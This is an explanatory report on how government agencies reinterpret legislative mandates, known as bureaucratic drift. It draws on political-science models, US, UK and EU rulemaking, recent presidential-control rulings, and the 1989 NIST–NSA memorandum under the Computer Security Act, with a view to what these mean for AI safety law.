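# How regulators reinterpret legislative mandates on new technology, and what this means for AI law

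## What does it mean to reinterpret a legislative mandate?

A legislative mandate is an instruction in a statute that a government agency must carry out, such as an order to write a safety rule, keep a register or enforce a duty. The agency often applies the instruction years later, to products that did not exist when the legislature passed the statute. It has to decide what the words require, and its answer can depart from what the legislature enacted. Political scientists call this gap bureaucratic drift, or agency drift.

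The same problem now arises in AI law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the most capable AI models, and what those laws achieve depends partly on officials who had no vote on them.

An imaginary statute will help to keep the ideas apart. Its one operative sentence obliges developers to test "powerful AI systems" before release.

### From statute to practice

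That sentence leaves nearly everything open, including what counts as powerful, what sort of test is required, and whether a trial with a hundred customers counts as release. A modern legislature usually settles some of this in the text and gives another body the legal power to make rules on the rest. Those rules bind people much as the statute does. The same body often publishes guidance, which is its own reading of the law. Guidance does not bind courts, but firms follow it closely because it shows where the regulator is likely to act. Enforcement comes last, through inspections, orders and fines, or their absence.

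In the United States, federal agencies write the rules, usually following the sequence described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency publishes a proposal, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, and then publishes a final rule with its responses to the comments. A White House office also reviews significant rules for their costs and their fit with the President's policy preferences, so a President who opposed a statute can still influence the rules made under it. Agencies can issue guidance without going through the public-comment procedure.

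In the United Kingdom, ministers make most of the detailed law, usually through statutory instruments, and ministers or regulators issue guidance and enforce the law. Parliament has little control over these instruments. According to the Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation*, members can almost never amend one, and around two-thirds of those laid before Parliament stay in force unless a House objects within 40 days. Ministers often also decide when parts of an Act take effect, using commencement orders to "turn on" provisions that Parliament has already passed, according to the Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation*. The same source adds that courts can quash secondary legislation but generally cannot quash an Act.

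In the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, adopt laws, and the member states are mostly responsible for applying them. EUR-Lex's *The European Union's secondary law* describes two ways the European Commission, the Union's executive, fills in the details. Delegated acts supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying it, and committees of member-state representatives supervise the Commission when it writes them. The Commission can also issue recommendations, which are not binding and cannot be challenged through the ordinary action for annulment.

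### Five things an agency can do with a mandate

Take the imaginary testing law again. The agency in charge of it could:

- *narrow* it, by defining "powerful" so tightly that only one system on the market has to undergo a test;
- *widen* it, by demanding the same tests for a spreadsheet program with a small forecasting feature;
- *delay* it, by consulting for five years on a testing standard without which the duty cannot start;
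- *turn it to another purpose*, by writing a test that mostly checks where developers bought their chips, so that a safety law works as a trade measure;
- *leave it unenforced*, by issuing a sound rule and then opening no case when companies release untested systems.

Turning a law to another purpose is known as conversion. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing was in restraint of trade as well. Courts, as well as agencies, can therefore redirect a mandate.

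The list runs both ways on purpose. A common picture of bureaucracy has officials forever grabbing more power, and the evidence does not fit it well. Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, studied how the US environmental and energy regulators applied ageing statutes to climate change and to new electricity markets. They found agencies that sometimes read their statutes to expand their jurisdiction and at other times deliberately shrank it, with an eye on their political overseers and on the risk of losing in court. (Why agencies lean one way or the other is a matter for the next section.)

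Whether a delay counts as drift depends on who had the authority to set the timetable. An American court can compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". A British minister who never brings a section into force may be using discretion that Parliament expressly granted. In both cases the public sees a law that has no effect, but only the American agency has departed from its instructions.

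### What looks like drift and is something else

When agencies interpret open wording, they are mostly filling gaps, which is legitimate. Lawyers have argued for decades over a hypothetical rule, "No vehicles in the park", which seems clear until someone asks about bicycles, ambulances or a wartime truck on a pedestal. *Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023) uses it to show why statutes come out vague. Legislators may write broadly to cover situations they cannot foresee, to leave the choice to the agency, or because they needed a vaguer phrase to reach a deal. Sometimes they did not think of the case. If the legislature left "powerful" undefined and told the agency to define it, an agency that picks a number is doing its job, even if many legislators would have picked another. Drift starts when the agency picks a number that the statute's words and purpose cannot support. A definition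 that exempted every existing system would clearly be drift, but many real definitions are harder to judge.

Coalition drift is a change of policy that happens because later legislators or governments want something different from what the enacting majority wanted. Suppose a new majority dislikes the testing law but lacks the votes to repeal it. In the United States, it can forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing the rule, a power that the Congressional Research Service lists among Congress's ordinary controls. The agency is then obeying elected politicians, though not the ones who passed the law, but from outside it looks just like an agency that has lost interest. A change is hard to classify when a new President's appointees rewrite a rule without a new statute, because it began with an election but the agency now does something the enacting legislature did not decide.

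Obsolescence doesn't require anyone to do anything. If the testing law defined "powerful" by a fixed amount of computing power, and engineers then learned to build equally capable systems with a tenth of it, the duty would shrink even if every official applied it faithfully. In the academic literature, Hacker and colleagues use "drift", without a qualifier, for something close to this. Their example is the US minimum wage, which is not indexed to inflation and loses value each year that Congress leaves it unchanged. They add that people who like the effect need only block the update, so obsolescence can be a deliberate strategy.

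Outdated laws also put pressure on agencies to drift from their mandates. A US law, the Delaney Clause, barred the Food and Drug Administration from approving food additives that "induce cancer". Later science showed that many popular additives carry at least a minimal risk, and the agency struggled to adapt the law's language. Freeman and Spence cite a 1988 article by Richard Merrill whose title gives two possible descriptions of the agency's response: "Repudiation of Congressional Choice or Reasoned Adaptation to Scientific Progress". Both are plausible, so choosing between them requires a test.

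### A test for drift

To test whether an agency has reinterpreted its mandate, we can compare its action with the statute's text, the statute's stated purpose, the amendments legislators accepted or rejected before it passed, and what the legislators who passed it later said about it. None of these is sufficient alone, and some deserve more weight than others.

The text comes first because it is the only thing the whole legislature voted on. But words rarely settle a dispute unless readers have some idea of what the legislature was trying to do. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) gives the example of the War Powers Resolution, which requires a US President to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941. Readers know that this doesn't satisfy the condition only because they understand that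 the law was meant to limit the President. Courts also sometimes refuse the literal reading. Brannon describes *Bond v. United States*, in which a woman had put toxic chemicals on a former friend's car door and mailbox. A federal statute made it a crime to use "any chemical weapon", but the Supreme Court held that it did not cover her conduct, partly to keep Congress out of purely local crime. A mismatch between a reading and the dictionary is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove the reading wrong.

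Evidence of a statute's purpose is easy to find and easy to abuse, because a determined lawyer can usually locate a helpful sentence in a preamble, committee report or speech. Judge Harold Leventhal compared the exercise to "looking over a crowd and picking out your friends". Brannon reports that judges disagree about how much of this material to trust. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has called committee reports particularly reliable, because they circulate with the bill and because members and their staff rely on them. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that a minority of members produce them and that people who expect litigation can plant statements in them. Nearly everyone who ranks these sources places floor speeches below committee reports. The legal scholar Bell avoids part of this dispute by arguing that official explanations deserve weight because the legislature gave them to the public, whatever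 its members privately wanted. On that view, the reason sponsors openly gave for a bill counts for much more than a sentence planted in an obscure report.

Amendments can be the most telling evidence. An accepted amendment becomes part of the text, and a rejected one shows that legislators were offered a specific option and declined it. If members voted down an exemption for free AI systems, and the agency then created the same exemption in guidance, the charge of drift looks strong. But members may have voted no for several reasons. *Interpreting Legislative Inaction*, by Eskridge, traces arguments from rejected proposals in the US Supreme Court back to the nineteenth century, and the justices have found them persuasive in some cases and unappealing in others. In *United States v. Estate of Romani*, Scalia recounts the Court's two reasons for giving no weight to some failed proposals. They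 contained other provisions that may have caused their defeat, and Congress may have thought that existing law already did what they proposed. He complained that even this took the argument too seriously, since it implied that a rejection without these complications would have counted. Similarly, members who voted against the exemption for free systems may have believed that the bill never covered those systems. The record of the debate on the amendment, if one survives, may show whether they did.

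Later statements are the weakest of the four. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sullivan v. Finkelstein*, Scalia mocked the American use of them, observing that judges never cite Canadian MPs on the meaning of a US statute but will cite members of Congress who neither voted on the statute nor considered it. Restricting the test to legislators who voted for the law avoids that absurdity, but a sponsor who compromised to get the bill through still has every reason to describe it afterwards as the bill she wanted. Her complaint is a good reason to investigate, but it is poor proof unless it matches what she said before the vote.

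### Does a legislature have an intent?

A deeper objection to the whole test is that Congress is a "they", not an "it", as the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle put it in 1992. On this view, a body of several hundred people has no single intention for an agency to depart from.

Part of the argument is mathematical. Suppose three equal groups of legislators disagree about who should test AI systems. The first group prefers government laboratories, then independent auditors, then the developers themselves. The second prefers auditors, then developers, then government. The third prefers developers, then government, then auditors. Two of the three groups prefer government to auditors, two prefer auditors to developers, and two prefer developers to government, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. If the chamber votes on the options in pairs, whichever one the chair holds back for the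 final vote will win, so the chair's agenda determines what appears to be the will of the majority. The rest of the argument concerns motive. One member may vote for testing because she expects it to catch dangerous systems, and another because he expects it to catch nothing and to quiet the voters. Members also trade votes, which hides their disagreements from anyone reading the tally.

This scepticism is close to orthodox among legal theorists. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning 2015) finds it in schools that agree on little else, including those that tell judges to follow a statute's purpose. The replies mostly change what "intent" means. Victoria Nourse, in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, calls the objection "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups do make decisions, and that looking for intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context.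 Doerfler accepts Shepsle's conclusion but not his reasoning. He argues that a group's intent is not the sum of its members' attitudes. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have agreed to let its general counsel handle such things. Members of Congress have not agreed to be bound by a bill's sponsors in this way, so Doerfler treats legislative intent as a useful fiction. The reader pretends that the statute had one author and asks what that author must have meant, given information that both lawmakers and the public had. Doerfler also reports an empirical reply from Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who argue that real legislatures are far more stable than the theory of circular majorities predicts.

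The objection is serious, but it applies to only some questions about a mandate. Manning finds legislative intent missing on the difficult issues that typically reach court, and many questions are easier than those. If a legislature voted to require tests before release, a rule allowing tests six months after release contradicts that decision, whatever individual legislators were thinking. But the legislature may not have decided whether a trial with a hundred customers counts as release. If it didn't, there is no basis for accusing a regulator of drift on that question.

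### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Even a perfect test for drift would show how often it happens only if someone applied it to a fair sample of mandates, and nobody has. The well-known cases drew attention because a company sued, a legislator complained or a journalist noticed. An agency that carries out its instructions competently draws no lawsuit and little coverage, and the same is true of one that departs from them in a way that suits everyone with the means to sue. A list of famous cases therefore leaves out both faithful execution and unnoticed drift, and a reader cannot tell from the list which omission is larger.

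Court cases also overrepresent agencies that widen their mandates. Widening a mandate creates an obvious plaintiff, usually a firm that faces new costs and can afford to sue, while the harm from quietly declining to enforce is spread over a public that may never learn of it. American law adds to this skew. The Congressional Research Service describes judicial review as a remedy for people aggrieved by final agency action, and review excludes decisions that a statute leaves to the agency's discretion. A burdensome rule is therefore easier to challenge in court than narrow guidance or a decision not to open a case.

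Official counts of rejected rules do not show how often agencies depart from their mandates. According to the Hansard Society, Parliament rejected only 16 statutory instruments between 1950 and June 2022, and the House of Commons rejected none after 1979. That could mean that ministers nearly always stay within what Parliament wanted. It could as easily mean that members let instruments through because they cannot amend them and often get no debate on them. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list every mandate in a set of statutes before knowing how any of them turned out, and then score each one for whether the agency departed from it. Case studies can show how drift happens and what it looks like, but ten of them cannot show whether agencies depart from one mandate in a hundred or from half.

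## Why do agencies depart from what legislators asked for?

Nobody has measured how often agencies depart from their mandates, but political scientists have explained in some detail what makes it possible. They start with a problem from economics, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and wants slightly different things. Legislatures have this problem with regulators, much as homeowners do with builders. Officials may care about their careers, budgets or independence, and legislators cannot easily check what officials are doing.

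Legislators can check on agencies themselves, through hearings and audits, or they can wait for someone to complain. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named these methods "police patrols" and "fire alarms". *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) explains that alarms appeal to legislators because interest groups already know the subject and will gladly tell their representatives when an agency acts against their interests. But alarms have the same bias as lawsuits. A developer that faces an unexpected test will complain sooner than the public will about a missing test it never hears about.

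Outsiders can't easily tell whether legislators control agencies. Congress rarely punishes an agency by cutting its budget or rejecting a nominee, and until the late 1970s most scholars inferred that courts and interest groups had more influence over agencies than Congress did. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran then pointed out that punishment would also be rare if Congress had perfect control, because officials who feared it enough would always do what Congress wanted.

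### Control through procedure

Legislators can also exert much of their control over an agency in advance. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat an agency's structure and procedures as part of the bargain that produced the statute. Each member of the enacting coalition, including the president, will later be tempted to pressure the agency to do something the others never agreed to, so they settle beforehand whom the agency must consult, what evidence it needs and who has to prove what.

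The burden of proof shows how much this can matter. Suppose the imaginary testing law from the previous section makes developers prove that a system is safe before they release it. An agency that does nothing then blocks every release. If the law instead makes the agency prove that a system is dangerous, the same officials with the same opinions would let every system through by doing nothing. Political scientists call writing such rules into a law "stacking the deck." Legislators hope it will keep the agency serving the law's original supporters after their coalition has broken up.

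*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) gives the example of military base closures. By 1988 many members of Congress wanted to close surplus bases, but none wanted to lose one at home, and Democrats feared that a Republican defense secretary would target their districts. Congress created a commission to propose closures and required that no more than half its staff be former Defense Department employees. The secretary had to accept or reject the commission's whole list, and Congress could then stop the closures only by rejecting all of them. The commission proposed closing 86 bases, and a motion to block the list failed overwhelmingly in the House.

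The evidence for deck-stacking in ordinary rulemaking is weaker. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the public-comment process when the US government changed how Medicare, its health insurance program for older people, pays physicians. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, whom a stacked procedure should have favored. Neal Woods surveyed state administrators and found that they thought elected officials had less influence over rules when agencies had to perform economic or risk analyses, especially cost-benefit tests. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts for such procedures, though perceived influence may differ from real influence.

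Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle raised a different problem in a commentary printed alongside the 1989 article. Protecting against agency drift tends to increase coalition drift. Annual budgets and frequent hearings let Congress correct an agency's leaders when they stray, but they also let the next Congress pull the agency away from the original law. Long fixed terms and independent funding limit the next Congress's influence, but they leave officials freer to follow their own views.

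Legislators can try to avoid this trade-off by writing everything into the statute. Epstein and O'Halloran quote the political scientist Terry Moe, who argues that an agency given instructions in "excruciating detail" has little discretion for anyone to abuse, but often cannot do its job well. When the technology changes quickly, the details also go out of date.

### How far can an agency move?

A simple model can measure an agency's freedom. Suppose policy on AI testing runs from 0 (no tests) to 100 (exhaustive tests of every system). One chamber of the legislature wants 60, the other wants 80, and they enact 70. Each chamber cares only about how close the policy is to the level it wants. The agency's leaders want 40.

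Suppose two legislative chambers compromise on a policy of 70, though one of them wanted 60. If the agency sets policy at 60, that chamber has what it wanted and will not vote to restore 70. The other chamber is unhappy but cannot legislate alone. If the agency went down to 59, both chambers would prefer 60 and could pass a bill to get it. An agency that wants a lower number and foresees this will stop at 60.

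If there is also a president who wants 45 and vetoes any bill that would move policy further from that, the agency can go down to 45. Both chambers would like to raise the number, but the president blocks them. At 44, all three would agree to raise it. In general, the agency gets the policy it prefers if that lies between the lowest and highest preferences of the players whose consent a new law needs. Otherwise, it gets the end of that range closest to its preference.

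| The agency wants | Outcome with two chambers | Outcome with a president at 45 as well |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 | 80 | 80 |

The table shows that the model applies to zealous agencies as well as reluctant ones. It also shows that an extra veto over legislation never reduces the agency's discretion and often increases it, because constitutional checks that make it hard to pass a law also make it hard to correct an agency.

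A president who wants 45 may have signed a law at 70 because policy stood at 0 before the law, and 70 is closer to 45 than 0 is. Or a predecessor may have signed it, in which case the slide from 60 to 45 is partly coalition drift.

Epstein and O'Halloran add a limit that does not depend on any new coalition. If the statute requires a policy between 65 and 75 and courts enforce those bounds, the agency that wants 40 can go no lower than 65. Congress has sometimes written numerical bounds into law, for example by confining farm price supports to between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark called parity. Courts can strike down a rule at 50, but they generally cannot write a better one.

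Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice, and they do not all fail in the same direction:

- The model assumes that legislators can see where policy is. A testing protocol does not come with a number on it, so an agency at 52 may persuade everyone that it is at 61.
- Passing a bill costs nothing in the model. Real legislators run out of time, and two chambers that both dislike a rule may still have a budget to pass first.
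- Legislators have no weapon in the model except a new statute. In reality they can hold hearings, cut funds and refuse nominees, all of which can keep an agency closer to the bargain.
- The president's veto is final in the model, but two-thirds of both chambers can override a real one.
- The agency knows what it wants. Epstein and O'Halloran concede that officials' preferences are hard to specify, since officials may be protecting a professional reputation, seeking a later job or obeying political superiors.

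The model is therefore best read as an estimate of how far an unwilling agency could depart from what legislators asked for without being stopped. It is not evidence that most agencies are unwilling.

The institutions involved also vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, the Commission normally has to propose a law before the Parliament and the Council can adopt it. When the Commission also applies the law, it therefore helps decide whether any drift of its own can be corrected. In Britain, a government with a secure majority can usually correct a regulator quickly, but it has less reason to correct its own ministers.

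### When do legislatures leave agencies room?

If legislators understand these risks, they should give less discretion to agencies they distrust. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992, most of them from a list that the political scientist David Mayhew had compiled for another purpose. Using summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, they scored each law by the share of its main provisions that gave the executive a choice to make. They then reduced the score in proportion to how many of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, reporting duties and compulsory hearings. For example, a law that gives the executive a choice in 10 of its 40 main provisions starts at 0.25, and if it contains seven of the fourteen constraints, its score is halved to 0.125.

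The average discretion score was 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated nothing, and only nine scored above 0.5. Tax law is at the low end. For example, none of the eighty major provisions in the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 gave the executive discretion. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that members of Congress keep tax policy for themselves because they can give valuable tax breaks to organized groups. Congress has the opposite incentive on airline safety, because legislators get little credit when planes land safely and plenty of blame when they crash. The Air Quality Act of 1967, which also dealt with a technical subject, scored 0.49.

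Congress gave the executive about four percentage points less discretion when the president's party did not control both chambers, a sizable difference compared with the average of 18 percent. Congress also delegated more on complex subjects, with complexity measured by how many hearings the responsible committees held. Over the period, the share of provisions that delegated power stayed fairly steady, but the constraints on that power grew.

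These results fit the theory, but the index is rough. It would give the same weight to a provision that let an agency define "powerful AI systems" and one that let it design the application form. It also measures how much discretion agencies received, not how they used it. Agencies could drift a great deal even where the score is low, if the few choices delegated to them were the important ones.

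In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan used statute length, a cruder measure that works in more countries. They reasoned that longer laws usually contain more specific instructions. They compared laws on Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes, across the American states, and labor laws across parliamentary democracies. State legislatures that disagreed with the executive wrote longer laws, mainly where legislators had the pay and professional support to do so. Legislatures that could block agency rules by other means wrote shorter ones. In the parliamentary systems, minority and coalition governments tended to produce longer laws than single-party majorities. Length is an imperfect guide because exemptions can also make a statute long.

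Still, the finding about resources matters for AI. Legislators sometimes write a vague statute because they trust the agency, but they may also distrust it and lack the resources to write anything more precise.

### Departures that need no hostile agency

In the spatial model, policy moves because the agency wants it to. Agencies also miss their targets for duller reasons.

Some agencies depart from their mandates because they cannot do the work. An agency that sincerely tries to follow its mandate but has no engineers may write rules that are looser or stricter than legislators intended. Threats do not help much, because officials who expect to fail anyway have less reason to try. A deadline, or a default rule that applies when the agency misses it, may produce timely action without making it competent. This is an obvious risk for AI regulators, who compete with developers for skilled staff,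 so this report returns later to the staffing of the EU's AI Office.

Agencies also depart from their instructions when laws conflict. One law might require developers to keep detailed records of dangerous incidents while another requires them to delete personal data. An official writing a rule under either law can't fully satisfy both. Different agencies often administer the two laws, and the outcome then depends on which agency has more influence. To the legislators behind the losing statute, the result looks like drift, although nobody set out to defy them.

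It can be hard to tell whether an agency that favors industry has departed from what legislators wanted. The economist George Stigler argued that politicians create regulators to serve favored constituents. If he is right about a particular agency, officials who favor the industry are doing what legislators intended. The political scientist Theodore Lowi thought that early American mandates were well designed, but that later ones were so open-ended that agencies began answering to whichever organized groups pressed them. On his account, industry influence can lead an agency away from the law's purpose. A rule that favors industry could fit either explanation, so evidence that an agency met often with companies does not by itself prove that it departed from its mandate.

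A law can also become outdated without a hostile agency, and in the spatial model the same stalemate that protects a wayward agency can keep legislators from updating the law. Suppose more and more systems escape the testing law's fixed computing-power threshold, and its effect falls from 70 to 60. The chamber that always wanted 60 will now block an update. If the president wants 45, the law's effect can fall to 45 before everyone agrees to act.

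Delegation is one remedy. In a formal model presented at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy*, an agency with some autonomy can soften such changes when a legislature needs more than a simple majority to act. An agency with power to adjust the threshold could bring the policy back to 70, but it could also keep the policy at 60. Legislators who give officials the freedom to repair a statute therefore also give them some freedom to change it.

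### The case for agencies as custodians

*Working with Statutes* (Bernstein and Rodríguez, 2025) concludes that agencies act as custodians of their statutes, roughly as a trustee looks after property for someone else. This differs from the account so far, which has assumed that officials will use whatever discretion they have. The study draws on 39 interviews with career civil servants and political appointees at eleven federal agencies. The interviews used open questions about particular projects and general practice.

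The custodian's job can be divided into two duties borrowed from private law. Under the duty of loyalty, officials are loyal to the statute and the program built on it, more than to Congress or the president. One official spoke of wanting to get along with Congress while remaining "a good steward to the program". At least one person working on a rule studies the statute's wording, though not everyone does. Under the duty of care, officials must make the statute work, so they gather evidence, hear from affected groups and members of Congress, consider the president's aims, and try to write a rule that will survive in court.

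This challenges the drift model. If officials are loyal to a statute, they may stay at 70 even when they could safely move to 60, and keep defending 70 after the politicians who chose it have left. We could then learn little about an agency's behavior from how far it could safely move.

But even the custodian account implies some drift. Bernstein and Rodríguez found that officials follow a sense of mission that is rooted in the statute but changes over time, and they consider this a strength because it keeps old laws useful as circumstances and technologies change. A legislator who voted for the original bargain might see the same process as a slow departure from it. Officials can sincerely try to serve a law's purpose and still adopt policies that the legislators who passed it would have rejected. They may also be less likely to notice the departure, because a gradual change in mission doesn't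 feel like disobedience.

Interviews are good evidence of how officials reason and divide up their work. Bernstein and Rodríguez checked many of the projects against the published rulemaking notices and found little trace of the process that officials had described in interviews. They acknowledge that they spoke only to people who wanted to talk, and that those people may have flattered themselves. To reduce that risk, they asked mostly about experiences instead of opinions and concentrated on points where officials in different positions agreed. They add that judicial opinions, which scholars routinely study, are self-serving too.

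That defense is fair, but agreement among 39 volunteers cannot show how often agencies depart from their statutes, and officials who share a professional culture may share its blind spots. The interviews are a reason not to assume that an agency with room to drift will do so, but they cannot establish that it won't. To find out whether custodians keep to the bargain, someone would have to apply the test for drift to their finished rules.

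Bernstein and Rodríguez wrote about the interview project in a 2023 article, so the officials they interviewed were probably describing how agencies worked before the federal government changed the rules on who decides what a statute means.

### Presidential control over legal readings

On February 18, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch in their official work. No employee may present a contrary reading as the government's position, whether in a regulation, in guidance or in court, without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general. Manes (2025), in *Executive Order on 'Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies'*, described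 the order as an expansion of presidential oversight.

Under the order, an agency's lawyers can still reach their own interpretation of a statute if neither the president nor the attorney general has issued an opinion on it. But the order also requires independent agencies, which Congress designed to work at some distance from the White House, to submit significant rules to it for review before publishing them. It lets the White House budget office restrict these agencies' spending on particular activities, so far as the law allows. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its bank regulation.

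Independent agencies' main protection was that the president could not freely fire their leaders. Congress let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, and a court dismissed his claims as moot, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

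On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter, holding 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the commission exercises executive power and that the president must therefore be able to remove its members at will. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* but left open whether the Federal Reserve and certain specialized courts may keep their removal protections.

In the spatial model, this is a large change. Previously, a president who wanted a policy of 45 helped a reluctant agency by vetoing bills that would correct it. A president who can dictate the agency's reading of the law, and fire leaders who resist, can also move a faithful agency from 70 to 45. A president who wants 10 can order a policy of 10 and veto the bill that would reverse it. The remaining checks are a court that rejects the reading, a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and pressure through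 the budget and the Senate's power over appointments.

Supporters of the ruling argue that it is democratic because voters elect the president but not commissioners. The majority also rejected the idea that independent agencies are above politics, reasoning that freedom from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress. That reasoning is consistent with Horn and Shepsle's work, since the Congress that pressures an agency today may not want what the enacting Congress wanted. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Congress had built many agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence. Slaughter's lawyers raised this reliance before the Court, which answered that the reliance was the problem.

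A later president can revoke the executive order with a signature, but the ruling rests on the Constitution, so Congress cannot restore the commissioners' protection by statute. Legislators who want a federal agency to keep applying a law after the next election now have to write more of their instructions into the text, including instructions about technology they may not yet understand.

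## What did agencies do with mandates on encryption and wiretapping?

In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress explicitly assigned one agency to set security standards for the government's unclassified computer systems and gave another an advisory role. Little more than a year after the Act became law, the two agencies signed an agreement that appeared to give the advisory agency something close to a veto.

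### Why Congress chose a civilian agency

The adviser was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secrets. The agency in charge was the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian body in the Commerce Department that soon became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had already developed the Data Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data, which banks used to protect money transfers.

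Congress was reacting to a directive that the Reagan administration issued in September 1984. The directive set up a committee to make security policy for classified information and "other sensitive information". Defense and intelligence agencies held 12 of the committee's 22 votes, an assistant secretary of defense chaired it, and the NSA's director managed its work. In 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined "sensitive" broadly, including economic, agricultural and industrial data. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) records the reaction. Raymond Kammer, the Bureau's deputy director, testified that the definition left out no data "that anyone would spend money on". Database companies feared restrictions on information already available in print, and bankers complained that the NSA had refused to recertify the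 Data Encryption Standard after 1988.

The administration withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987, but the 1984 directive remained in force, and the committee wanted to fix the problem by statute. Defense officials objected that a bigger role for the Bureau would duplicate work they were already doing well. Kammer supported the bill, though he conceded that the NSA had technical skills the Bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

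Under the committee's bill, the Bureau would write the standards and the secretary of commerce would issue them. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them consistent with civilian needs, and the committee explained that the Bureau should treat them as "advisory". The president could overrule a standard but could not delegate that power, and had to notify two congressional committees promptly after using it. The bill also required the Bureau to coordinate closely with the NSA and, as far as feasible, to keep its standards compatible with those for classified systems. The committee wrote that "final authority" over standards for sensitive information rested with the Bureau, in case readers took this last requirement to give the NSA that authority.

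### The 1989 memorandum

In late March 1989, NSA director William Studeman and Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, signed a memorandum of understanding on how their agencies would carry out the Act (The Christian Science Monitor, *COMMERCE DEPARTMENT TO PROTECT SENSITIVE INFORMATION*, 1989). On May 4, Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained its terms to a House subcommittee. The table summarizes his testimony, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989).

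| Clause | What the agencies agreed | Socolar's concern |
|---|---|---|
| I.3 | NIST accepts the NSA's ratings of "trusted" computer systems without evaluating them again | NIST may have to give up its own evaluations |
| I.6 | NIST asks for the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters, from research to endorsement | Acceptable in itself, but the memorandum gives NIST no matching research role |
| II.2 | The NSA runs research on cryptography, trusted technology, telecommunications security and personal identification | The same gap makes the NSA look dominant in research |
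| II.5 | On request, the NSA assesses espionage threats to federal systems and recommends solutions | The Act gave NIST the job of studying these systems' weaknesses |
| III.5 | Each agency appoints three members of a six-person working group | The group's scope is unclear |
| III.7 | The group reviews security techniques before the public sees them, and either agency can appeal a dispute | The NSA gains a route to the president that the Act did not give it |

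Clause III.7 matters most because it let an agency that preferred no new technique block one for some time just by disagreeing. Suppose NIST wanted to develop a new way of protecting tax records and the NSA's three members objected. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the president. NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved.

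NIST defended the clause by reading it narrowly. It argued that because the clause covered techniques "to be developed", the group would review only proposed research projects and would have no power to approve standards. Socolar replied that even this limited review gave the NSA a significant part in work the Act had assigned to NIST, since the NSA could hold up a project that NIST thought justified.

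Clause III.7 fits the Act badly. Congress had left NIST to decide how far the NSA's guidelines suited civilian systems, but the clause stopped NIST from acting on its decision. It also made a disclosure rule easy to avoid. If the president vetoed a finished standard, two committees would be told, but if the president settled a dispute before NIST had a standard to issue, there would be no formal veto to report.

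Still, Socolar was describing what the memorandum allowed, only weeks after the agencies signed it. He noted that it did not legally bind the secretary of commerce and that NIST might yet keep firm control. He worried about how much influence the NSA appeared to retain, "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

### From the working group to the Clipper chip

The working group went on to develop the Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper chip, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that considers the memorandum an attempt to undo the Act. The Digital Signature Standard was a federal method for checking who had signed an electronic file and whether anyone had altered it. The Clipper chip scrambled telephone calls but let investigators with legal authority unscramble them.

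The agencies' statements confirm part of this account. In a document archived by PRIVACY Forum, the NSA wrote that it had designed technical modifications to the signature standard to meet NIST's requests. Kammer (1994) testified to the Senate, in *Statement of Raymond G. Kammer*, that the NSA designed the chip's encryption method, called Skipjack, and applied it to telephone calls "in consultation with NIST" and law enforcement. The claim that the agencies worked through the six-person group rests on EPIC's account.

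A telephone with the chip encrypted each call with a temporary session key. The chip also sent a block of data from which investigators could recover the session key if they had another key unique to that chip. The government split the chip's key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department, an arrangement called key escrow. To decrypt a call, investigators had to present legal authorization and the chip's serial number to both, then combine the two parts.

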